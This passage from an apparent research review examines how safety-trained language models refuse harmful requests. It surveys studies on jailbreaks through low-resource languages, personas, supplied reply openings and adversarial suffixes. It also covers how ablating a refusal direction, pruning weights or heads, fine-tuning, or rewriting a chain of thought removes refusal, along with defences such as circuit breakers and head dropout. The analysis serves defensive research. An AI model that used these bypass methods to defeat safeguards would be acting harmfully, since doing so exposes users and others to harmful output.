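| Model and adversarial collection | Model's own refusals | Internal detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, SALAD-Bench | 0.270 | 0.976 |
| Qwen 7B, SALAD-Bench | 0.437 | 0.985 |
| Qwen 7B, WildJailbreak | 0.483 | 0.907 |
| Llama-3 8B, SALAD-Bench | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Llama-2 7B, HarmBench adversarial | 0.832 | 0.797 |

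Each collection contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so labelling every prompt harmless would score 0.333. Gemma's refusals scored lower, yet its activations separated the two kinds almost perfectly. Gemma must therefore have failed to refuse many harmful prompts whose harmfulness could be read from its activations. This does not show that any later layer uses that information.

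The evidence for suppression and the evidence for persistence conflict less than the two papers' conclusions do. Both Ball and colleagues and Yin and colleagues found that the signal weakened but seldom disappeared. Both derived their direction by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts near the end of the prompt, but one study called it harmfulness and the other called it refusal. Ball and colleagues measured it in the whole residual stream, where contributions of opposite sign cancel, while Yin and colleagues measured it in separate heads, where they don't. A successful jailbreak can lower the sum of these contributions below what a refusal requires while many of them stay high. Whether the model still detects the harm depends on which later components read the individual contributions, which neither study measured.

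### Requests in other languages

Translation is a clear case of mismatched generalisation, because it keeps the meaning of a request and adds no instruction to comply. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues gave three models 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Llama-3.1 8B answered 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B, the safest of the three, answered 0.4% in English and 56.6% in Yoruba.

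The English refusal direction still had some effect in Yoruba. Removing it raised Gemma's compliance from 57% to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance to 28%, though in most other languages adding it stopped compliance completely. The models can therefore refuse in Yoruba, but the requests often fail to trigger refusal.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is high when prompts lie much closer to their own group than to the other. Their results for Llama-3.1 8B only partly support the explanation.

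| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 |

English has the best separation and the fewest harmful answers. Yoruba has better separation than German, but the model answered over 20 times as many harmful requests in Yoruba as in German. The score measures how distinct the two groups are in any direction, whereas a refusal requires them to differ along the direction that triggers it.

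For this reason, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tried to separate recognition from refusal. They translated 385 harmful requests and matched harmless versions into 18 languages, in four tiers from English and Spanish down to Yoruba and Guaraní, and tested Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. Llama's attack success rate rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the lower two. These rates may be somewhat high, because any coherent reply that was not a refusal counted as a success, even if it was useless.

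In the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), probes could still tell harmful from harmless requests very well, although the models often answered the harmful ones. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation, meaning that the harm signal exists but contributes too little to the refusal direction. For example, if a refusal requires 3 units along that direction, a harm signal of length 6 at 30° to it contributes 5.2 units and triggers a refusal. At 75°, the same signal contributes only 1.6 units and the model answers, although a probe trained for that language can still read all 6 units.

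For the lowest tier, they report a different failure. In late layers, probes for Yoruba and Zulu did little better than guessing, so the model may not have represented the harm in a usable form. Adding a refusal direction would push the model towards refusing both harmful and harmless requests, because it could not restore the missing distinction between them.

The subthreshold account has weak points. Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language on pairs in which a phrase such as "inciting violence" became "encouraging peace", so a probe could succeed by detecting the tone of a few words. Also, if weak harm signals were the main cause of weak refusal signals, the two should be positively correlated across languages. The correlation was 0.53 in Qwen, but −0.68 in Llama and −0.79 in Aya.

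*Minionese* also tested requests written in another script and English requests with only the harmful phrase translated. Changing the script was a very effective jailbreak for some languages, but for others it led to safer responses than the English baseline. Partial translation had a moderate success rate in every tier. Ifebi and colleagues propose a separate mechanism for each method, but most of their internal measurements come from ordinary translation.

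### Personas

Role-play attacks ask the model to adopt another persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how doing so changes activations in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions under five system prompts per character. They then computed a vector for each character by averaging the activations over the replies in which the model took on that role.

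The largest source of variation among these vectors was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other, with the model's default persona close to that second end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a difference in means:

$$a = \mu_{\text{default}} - \mu_{\text{roles}}$$

The axis runs from the average activation over the roles the model fully adopts to the average activation when it behaves normally. Lu and colleagues found that pushing activations away from the default end made models more willing to take on other identities, and that larger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Pushing towards the default end reinforced harmless behaviour. Steering along the axis changed how often persona-based jailbreaks succeeded.

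To stabilise a model, Lu and colleagues limit how far its activations can move along the axis. If the normal range has a lower limit of 2, an activation at 5 stays as it is and one at 0.5 moves up to 2. Ordinary steering would shift both. They report that this capping reduced harmful replies, including under persona-based jailbreaks, without lowering the model's capabilities.

Capping also helped in conversations that contained no attack. In one simulated exchange with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from its default persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this. Harmful replies can therefore also follow from a change in the character the model is playing, even when nobody has disguised a request or deliberately suppressed a refusal.

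On this account, refusal is partly a habit of the assistant character, and a persona attack weakens the habit by changing the character. The model could still recognise a request as harmful while complying with it. But the default persona refuses and many of the others don't, so the axis may contain part of the refusal direction. Researchers could test this by removing the refusal direction from the axis and repeating the capping experiment. If capping still stopped persona attacks, the persona would affect refusal independently of that direction. Otherwise, the attacks would be another way of weakening the same refusal signal.

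## What safety training builds, and whether it can be made sturdier

To separate what safety training added from what pretraining had already put there, researchers compare a model before and after safety training, or train several copies in different ways and examine the internals of each. They cannot learn this by editing a finished model. Some then change the training to remove a suspected weakness. If refusal fails because it depends on one direction, a few heads or the first few words of the reply, training that spreads it across more of the model and more of the reply should make jailbreaks harder.

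### Small changes to the weights

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small 24-layer model that predates chat models. Their analysis starts from the output of an MLP layer:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The vector $k_i$ determines what neuron $i$ responds to, $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and $\sigma$ is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose $v_i$ pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305.

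They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered toxicity to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed, and all the model's parameters kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their old values. But tiny changes in many earlier neurons added up to an offset in the residual stream, which made the toxic neurons respond less. When the researchers enlarged the $k_i$ of just seven toxic neurons, toxicity returned to 0.458.

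Lee and colleagues explain that this last edit widens the region in which the neurons fire. In their formula, however, multiplying $k_i$ by a positive number never changes the sign of $k_i \cdot x$. Unless the bias terms omitted from the formula matter greatly, the edit must work by amplifying neurons that still fired weakly. Either way, DPO had left the toxic vectors usable. Later results on chat models are consistent with this. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction already active in base models, and Llama-2 stayed nearly as safe when Zhou and colleagues restored its pretrained attention weights.

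In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) asked how such small changes affect unsafe inputs in particular. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines an operation with an object. Only the combination makes an input unsafe, as with "design" and "bomb". They applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning (which also trains the model away from the unwanted answer), and repeated parts of the analysis on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

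They examined the change in an MLP layer's weights, $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. This change acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones, and most of its output lay in directions the old weights could not produce. For example, suppose the old weights pass on the first of two numbers and drop the second, and $\Delta W$ adds back three times the second.

| Input | Output before safety training | Output after |
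|---|---|---|
| Safe (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Unsafe (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Jailbreak (2, 0.1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0.3) |

After safety training, later layers separate unsafe inputs from safe ones, but they barely separate jailbreaks from safe inputs. With training, a single direction also came to account for about 62% of the variance in activations for unsafe inputs, compared with 12% for safe inputs. This fits the finding that one direction can control refusal.

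Jain and colleagues also scaled the weight change $\Delta W$ up beyond its trained size. This made the models with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved their performance on safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ helps cause refusal. Their explanation of jailbreaks is less certain. They conclude that a model processes a successful jailbreak as if it were safe, but they analysed only successful attacks, which by definition produce the same behaviour as safe inputs. Yin and colleagues have since found many attention heads in Llama models whose harm-related output changes little when an attack succeeds.

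### How few weights refusal needs

A small change in the weights could still depend on most of the network. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, measured how much of it refusal needs in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models. One of their methods estimates how much the model's prediction error would change if a single weight $W_{ij}$ were zero:

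$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,W_{ij}\,\nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}\,\big|$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the error on a set of replies. Wei and colleagues computed the score once on refusals to harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary ones. Because many weights serve both, they selected those that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary answers.

These weights made up about 3% of the total, or some 200 million weights in the smaller model. Removing them raised attack success from 0 to over 90% and largely preserved general ability, though the test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Later studies have found smaller targets. Zhou and colleagues needed only three attention heads, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites work by Kazemi and colleagues in which a single neuron was enough to bypass refusal.

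Wei and colleagues also tried to protect the critical weights by freezing them during fine-tuning on harmful examples. This helped only when the fine-tuning was slight. They suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the old mechanism, so preserving the weights that refusal depends on may not be enough to preserve refusal.

### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the effect of safety training along the length of the reply. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. At each token $k$ of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, they compared the predictions of a safety-trained model with those of its base model:

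$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

In both Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, the safety-trained model differed from the base model far more over the first few tokens of a reply than later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, because training has mostly changed how a reply begins.

A base model rarely gives a harmful reply if the reply begins with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, and starting its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%. A base model has already learned how text continues after an apology, so safety training only has to make the apology likely. Ordinary training also does little to teach a model more than that. People who write example replies don't start to help and then refuse, and a model that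 always opens with a refusal never produces a half-finished harmful answer for reinforcement learning to penalise.

A low divergence at later tokens doesn't prove that refusal is shallow. If the trained model had a 2% chance of breaking off at every later token and the base model had a 0.1% chance, the divergence at each token would be only about 0.04, but the trained model would break off within 100 tokens 87% of the time. Qi and colleagues therefore also needed a behavioural test. When they started the reply with increasingly long portions of the harmful answers, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%, which shows that these models did have a low chance of recovery.

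Shallow alignment also helps explain why fine-tuning undoes refusal so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on a small set of harmful examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates, and the predictions for the first few tokens changed most. Many weights can influence those predictions, which may be why freezing 3% of the weights did so little to preserve refusal. A training objective that limits changes to the first tokens' probabilities made refusal last longer under fine-tuning.

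*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the template tokens that open the assistant's turn, inserted them in the middle of a harmful reply, and read the activations there. Harmful and harmless replies were easy to tell apart at these tokens, and became easier as the reply went on. The signal was much weaker at the tokens the model had generated. A model that keeps writing a harmful answer may therefore have the information it would need to stop. Some of that information must come from the harmful text already written, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the model had recognised the original request.

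### Teaching a model to stop partway

If refusal fails because it is only a few tokens deep, training a model to refuse later in its reply should help. Qi and colleagues trained on examples in which the reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After this training, the model's predictions deep into harmful answers differed more from the base model's, and the model better resisted supplied openings, adversarial suffixes and repeated random sampling. The gain against supplied openings is the least surprising, since the training examples resemble that attack. Better resistance to suffixes is stronger evidence that shallow refusal was the problem, because suffixes come before the reply and the training examples contain nothing like them.

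*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from staged preference training. In three models, staged training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as much in total as standard DPO did. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. The paper attributes the models' better resistance to supplied openings to this stronger suppression deeper into the reply.

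But suppression increased by about the same factor throughout the reply, so the share deep in the reply can't have grown much. These models may therefore resist attacks because their safety training is stronger overall. A test of depth alone would compare two models with equal total suppression, one with it concentrated at the start of the reply and the other with it spread throughout.

### Three ways to train the same refusal

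The studies above mostly examine one kind of training at a time. Nguyen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B each in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a preference method similar to DPO.

They then used activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find which components mattered. The effect of patching a component is

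$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where $L$ compares the scores of the likeliest refusing and complying tokens. A value of 1 means that the patch makes the harmful run behave like the harmless one, so the component supports refusal. A negative value means that the component works against refusal. The attack column gives results on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak, and the next column gives refusals of 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

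| Model and training | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused | Components with most effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 47.8% | 59.6% | One attention head |
| Llama, with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | One late MLP |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | Several MLPs |
| Gemma, supervised | 44.2% | 36.0% | Heads and MLPs about equally |
| Gemma, with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% | A few late MLPs |
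| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% | Heads and MLPs about equally |
| Qwen, supervised | 35.3% | 62.4% | MLPs |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% | MLPs |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% | MLPs |

The training method changed the circuit in Llama and Gemma, while Qwen relied on MLPs with every method. In all three models, the refusal directions produced by supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction produced by training with reasoning.

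The Gemma results count against the idea that spreading refusal across a model's components makes it robust. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal evenly, yet attacks succeeded 13 times as often after supervised fine-tuning as after ORPO. Llama's single dominant head opposes refusal (its effect was −0.33), so removing it should make the model refuse more, which means Llama isn't a simple case of fragile safety.

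ORPO's lower attack rates may be partly due to its data. It needs paired replies, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts built from BeaverTails, while the other two methods used 4,000 BeaverTails prompts and 16,000 harmless ones. Preference training can also weaken refusal. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on people's preferences between chatbot replies lowered refusal of unsafe prompts by 9.1 percentage points on average. The drop was 6.8 points in a branch of the model whose final stage of pretraining had focused on safety. The traits that the preferred replies share probably matter as much as the training method.

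Nguyen and colleagues also link circuits to particular weaknesses. On a separate test, Llama and Gemma with supervised fine-tuning were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar framings, which the researchers attribute to reliance on attention heads. Qwen resisted these framings but remained weaker against encoded requests, which they attribute to its MLPs. But Qwen showed much of this pattern before their training. The base model failed on over 70% of requests in both encoding categories and on 33.3% across all seven equal-sized categories, so its average failure rate on the other five was below 19%.

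### Which trained models resist steering

Nguyen and colleagues next added each model's refusal direction while it ran, to see whether steering could improve safety after training. In Gemma, they compared steering at the layers where the direction was strongest with steering at the layers where patching had the most effect. For the version trained with reasoning, steering cut attack success from 36.0% to 17.2% at the first set of layers, but only from 38.0% to 32.8% at the second. The best layers for reading a refusal signal can evidently differ from those where patching has the most effect.

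Steering barely affected the version of Qwen trained with reasoning, with attack success at 32.4% before steering and 30.8% at the highest strength. It reduced attack success on supervised Qwen from 32.8% to 5.6%, but also reduced the model's score on 200 MMLU questions from 59.0% to 30.0%. Llama lost general ability under every training method. Its MMLU scores of 28.5% to 35.5% were not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Moderate steering reduced them to between 0 and 4%, which means the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers.

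Gemma with ORPO barely changed when steered further towards refusal, but only 3.2% of attacks worked on it to begin with. Steering it away from refusal reduced needless refusals from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only to 4.0% and the MMLU score stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues' own results therefore suggest that the model can be corrected, although they describe it as resistant to correction. Steering a single attention head was far less useful. It had little effect or did slight harm in Gemma, and it made the supervised Llama model repeat one word.

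They conclude that no single method they tried can spread refusal widely, keep it separate from general ability and also allow small, targeted corrections. They tested one model of 8 or 9 billion parameters per family and trained it once with each method, so chance variation between runs could explain some of the differences between methods.

### Training against the loss of one direction

The most direct response to a single point of failure is to train the model to cope without it. Yu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. On some training steps, they remove the refusal direction from the activations while the model processes a harmful request, and still train it to refuse. This takes far less computation than ordinary adversarial training, which has to search for an attack at every step. Removing the direction stands in for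 those attacks, on the theory that many of them work by weakening it. They report better resistance to a range of attacks in three models, which gives the theory some support.

A model trained this way must build some refusal signal outside the old direction, but it may still be vulnerable to directional ablation. For example, if the old signal has strength 5, training adds a perpendicular signal of strength 4, and the model refuses when the sum exceeds 3, then removing the old direction leaves 4 and the model still refuses. But someone who computes a new difference-in-means direction from the retrained model gets (5, 4), and removing that one direction erases both signals. A fair test must therefore recompute the direction after training. The defence would hold up better if the two signals arose in different layers or on different requests.

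### Disrupting harmful answers instead of strengthening refusal

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, do not depend on refusal at all. They target the activations that a model needs to write a harmful answer. Training compares the model's current activations $h$ with the original model's activations $h_0$ on the same text, and adds two penalties:

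$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h, h_0)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \lVert h - h_0 \rVert$$

The first penalty falls to zero once the model's activations on harmful text are perpendicular to the original ones. The second keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. If the original activation $h_0$ on a harmful answer is (4, 3), moving the new activation $h$ to (−3, 4) removes the first penalty without changing the vector's length. Later layers then no longer receive the input they learned to use, and the model may produce nonsense where an ordinary model would refuse or comply.

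Circuit breakers rely on a different assumption, that any successful jailbreak has to make the model represent the harmful content it writes, even though suffixes, personas and supplied openings may defeat refusal in different ways. Zou and colleagues reported strong protection against kinds of attack that the training had not included. Researchers have since got past circuit breakers with attacks designed for them, so a model can evidently produce a harmful answer without the activations that training disrupted.

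*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) points out that the training data for the released circuit-breaker models included XSTest, a common test of over-refusal. This makes it harder to judge how often circuit breakers cause needless refusals, because XSTest isn't a fair test of models trained on it. For its own comparison, the study retrained circuit breakers on Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B without the XSTest prompts.

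### Spreading refusal over more heads

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked attention heads for each request by the size of their output along the refusal direction, then removed the highest-ranked ones. Llama-3 8B began to give harmful answers when 50 of its 1,024 heads were removed. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, the same model still refused almost every request after 20 heads were removed. The two experiments differed in how the heads were chosen as well as in how many were removed.

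Their ranking ignores the sign of each head's output, so it can include heads that oppose refusal. Removing a large number of heads also damages the model as a whole. In Qwen 7B, no replies began with an apology for not understanding when 50 heads were removed, but 46% did when 200 were removed. If the rate of harmful answers fell at that point, it would not mean that safety had returned.

To spread refusal across more attention heads, Huang and colleagues randomly switched off half the heads in every layer while training the models on refusals to 256 harmful instructions, but left all heads on for ordinary instructions. Because any head might be off, the model has to learn to refuse with many different subsets of heads. The table shows the share of attacks that produced harmful replies before and after this training, along with refusals of harmless requests that look harmful.

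| Model | AutoDAN | Adversarial suffixes | Random-search attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% | 14.5% → 13.3% |

These gains are large, and the side effects were small. Needless refusals barely changed, and most scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by less than two points. By contrast, when Chu and colleagues simply strengthened an existing refusal circuit, needless refusals increased in five of six models.

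Removing top-ranked heads also did much less damage after the training, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that safety now depends on more heads. That result was almost guaranteed, because the models had been trained to refuse with half their heads missing. It shows that the training worked as intended, but not that spreading safety across more heads stopped the jailbreaks. The trained models were compared with the original ones, so the gains also include the effect of extra refusal training. Repeating the training with every head left on would show how much the random removal contributes.

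The figures would also be more informative if each attack searched for new prompts against the retrained model than if it reused prompts that had worked on the original. Optimised prompts are so fragile that any retraining might break them for a while.

*NeuroBreak* (2025) takes the opposite approach and retrains only the neurons it has identified as safety-related, using successful jailbreaks paired with refusals. If refusal is fragile because it is concentrated in a few components, this retraining should stop the attacks it was trained on but leave the model open to new ones, while randomly removing heads should help against both. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same model with new attacks.

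Spreading refusal over many heads may still leave it dependent on a single direction. If a hundred heads all write along one direction, the model would keep refusing after losing any ten of them but would stop if someone removed the direction. Directional ablation on Huang and colleagues' retrained models would show whether their method had produced new refusal signals or more copies of the old one.

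## Refusal in reasoning models and tool-using agents

Most of the models discussed so far begin their reply straight after the chat template, so the refusal decision is largely fixed by the time they process the last post-instruction token. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often many sentences long, before replying. An agent can also call tools, which are functions that look up a record, send a message or run code. Both changes create new ways for refusal to arise or fail.

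### How written reasoning changes the mechanism

An attention head in layer 10 reads the vectors from earlier positions as they enter layer 10. Anything layer 20 adds at one position can therefore reach later positions only in layers above 20. Generated text removes this restriction. When the model turns its final-layer output into a token, the token's embedding enters the next position at the bottom of the network, and heads in every layer can then attend to it.

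If a model writes in its reasoning that a request is illegal and that it should decline, that conclusion becomes part of the input to the reply. The decision can then persist in the text as well as in the activations. An edit that changes what the model writes can also keep affecting the reply after the researcher switches it off, because the changed text is still in the input.

### Whether the reasoning decides the outcome

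In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested whether the chain of thought influences refusal in four open models. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five chains of thought and five replies from each chain. They used the StrongREJECT rubric to score every reply from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a full harmful answer). If the reasoning matters, replies that share a chain of thought should have more similar scores than replies that share only the prompt.

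| Model | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the drop in standard deviation comes from using small groups. If one of 25 replies scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is 0.20 overall but averages only 0.08 over five groups of five, even if the reasoning has no influence. This effect is too small to explain the fall in gpt-oss-20b or the results on some individual prompts. For one request about identity theft, the five chains of thought from R1-Distill-Llama-8B led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation among the ten replies that followed each.

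On prompts like this one, the outcome in R1-Distill-Llama-8B often depended on the first sentence of the reasoning. Over 15 runs, an opening that described the request as someone else's question averaged 0.00, while one that treated the task as the model's own averaged 0.98. The same sentences had similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher model. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually.

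Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, conclude that reasoning contributes little to safety. In four open reasoning models, a probe on the first reasoning token's activation predicted whether the model would refuse, scoring 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The token's text alone predicted almost nothing, so the information came from the model's processing of the prompt. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model became both less likely to answer harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

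These results are compatible with a causal role for reasoning. Suppose that for each of 90 prompts out of 100, a model either always refuses or always answers, and that its reasoning determines the other ten outcomes at random. A probe could predict 95 outcomes correctly on average, the 90 fixed ones and half of the rest, even though the reasoning determines every uncertain case.

Ri and colleagues also cut chains of thought short and found that replies to the same fragment mostly agreed with each other once the fragment contained 20% of the reasoning. If the model replied directly from each fragment, as the method seems to imply, this agreement shows that it had a settled answer at that point, though the remaining reasoning might still have changed it.

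### Directions from the prompt and from the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each model, one from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the average over all reasoning tokens. For both, they compared cases the model consistently refused with cases it consistently answered. They then applied directional ablation at every layer and position. The harmfulness scores below come from 24 prompts all four unedited models refused, and the refusal rates come from the full test set of 487 prompts.

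| Model | Harmfulness score: prompt direction removed | Harmfulness score: reasoning direction removed | Refusals: unedited | Refusals: prompt direction removed | Refusals: reasoning direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.56 | 0.52 | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

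The reasoning direction works clearly better only in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On the 24 prompts, the prompt direction does slightly better in the other three models. In gpt-oss-20b, 40% of generations never finished after the researchers removed the prompt direction, and each of those counted as 0. The finished ones must have averaged about 0.94, compared with 0.54 for the reasoning direction. The prompt direction therefore has the stronger effect on refusal in that model, but removing it also does more damage to the model.

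This comparison can't show whether refusal is determined in the prompt or in the reasoning, because the researchers measured the two directions in different places but applied both edits to the prompt, the reasoning and the reply. The directions generally had low cosine similarity, so more than one direction can affect refusal here, as in plain chat models.

Removing the reasoning direction also reduced general ability more than Arditi and colleagues had found in the largest plain chat models, where most benchmark scores moved by about a point. Scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. This larger drop does not necessarily mean that the refusal direction is more entangled with ability in reasoning models, because the tests differ and a small error has more chances to spread through a long chain of thought.

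### Steering with the reasoning fixed, removed or rewritten

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the text from that of the activations. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench that R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused, and steered the model away from refusal by subtracting a difference-in-means direction. They measured the direction at either the end of the prompt or the end of the reasoning, and varied the reasoning before the reply.

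| Steering direction | Reasoning before the reply | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| From end of prompt | Original | 39% |
| From end of reasoning | Original | 43% |
| From end of prompt | None | 70% |
| From end of prompt | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The last row is the best evidence that the reasoning text can determine whether a model refuses. The model wrote its reply without any edit to its activations, yet it answered 48 requests it had previously refused. The rewritten reasoning may have contained part of a harmful answer. If so, it would work much like supplying the opening of a model's reply, which defeats shallow refusal in plain chat models.

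The original reasoning also limits the effect of steering. With the reasoning in place, the steered model still refused about 60% of requests. When it was removed, the share of requests the steered model answered rose to 70%, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning actively rebuilds the refusal signal. They don't report how often the model answers with neither reasoning nor steering, so some of the rise could come from removing the reasoning alone.

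Steering and rewritten reasoning also reinforce each other. Separately, they got the model to answer 39% and 48% of the time, and together they did so 94% of the time. If their effects were independent, the combined rate would be about 68%. We would expect the higher rate if both act on the same refusal signal, since two changes that are each too small to bring it below the threshold can do so together.

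The 94% result also makes the previous experiment harder to interpret, in which removing a prompt direction had only a modest effect on the same model. Yang and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues contrasted refused with answered cases among harmful and borderline requests. The studies also removed their directions differently, one by subtraction and the other by ablation. The prompt direction's modest effect may therefore come from how the researchers computed and applied it.

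Scoring also needs more care in these models. When Yang and colleagues checked 50 replies by hand, searching for stock phrases found only 36% of the refusals. A safety classifier agreed with the human labels 86% of the time, so the gap between 39% and 43% isn't meaningful, but the one between 39% and 94% is too large to be a scoring error.

### A late drop in the refusal signal

Some reasoning models seem likely to refuse until their reasoning ends, and then comply. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token position. In models with weak safety, the probe's refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models, then fell sharply at the fixed template tokens that close the reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning and the reasoning version of Qwen3 showed little or no drop.

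The closing tokens link the reasoning to the reply, much as the post-instruction tokens link the request to the reply in a plain chat model. Yin, Leong and colleagues used the probe to measure each attention head's contribution at the drop and found a small group of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that suppress refusal. Disabling the strongest 3% brought attack success below 10%. Without any heads disabled, the two distilled models they studied most closely gave harmful answers to about 32% of JailbreakBench requests.

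The probe alone would be weak evidence because it reads the last layer, which mainly encodes the next token, and inside a closing marker the next token is nearly always the same. The score could therefore fall without any change in the decision. The effect of disabling the heads is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that they cause the whole drop. The study also did not examine the MLP layers.

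The drop also shows that a model's reply can depart from the reasoning before it. Yin, Leong and colleagues found that forcing a model to stop reasoning early reduced the drop and led to more refusals. If the same holds for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on Yang and colleagues' requests, the model would answer few of them without reasoning or steering, which would support their reading of the 70% result.

Training on examples with a large drop can repair much of the weakness. Fine-tuning on 700 such examples, chosen from about 40,000, lowered attack success on JailbreakBench to 3% and 5% in the two distilled models, compared with 1% and 2.5% after fine-tuning on the full set. The main comparison didn't include a random sample of 700 examples, so it's unclear how much the selection helped.

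### Refusing in words and acting through tools

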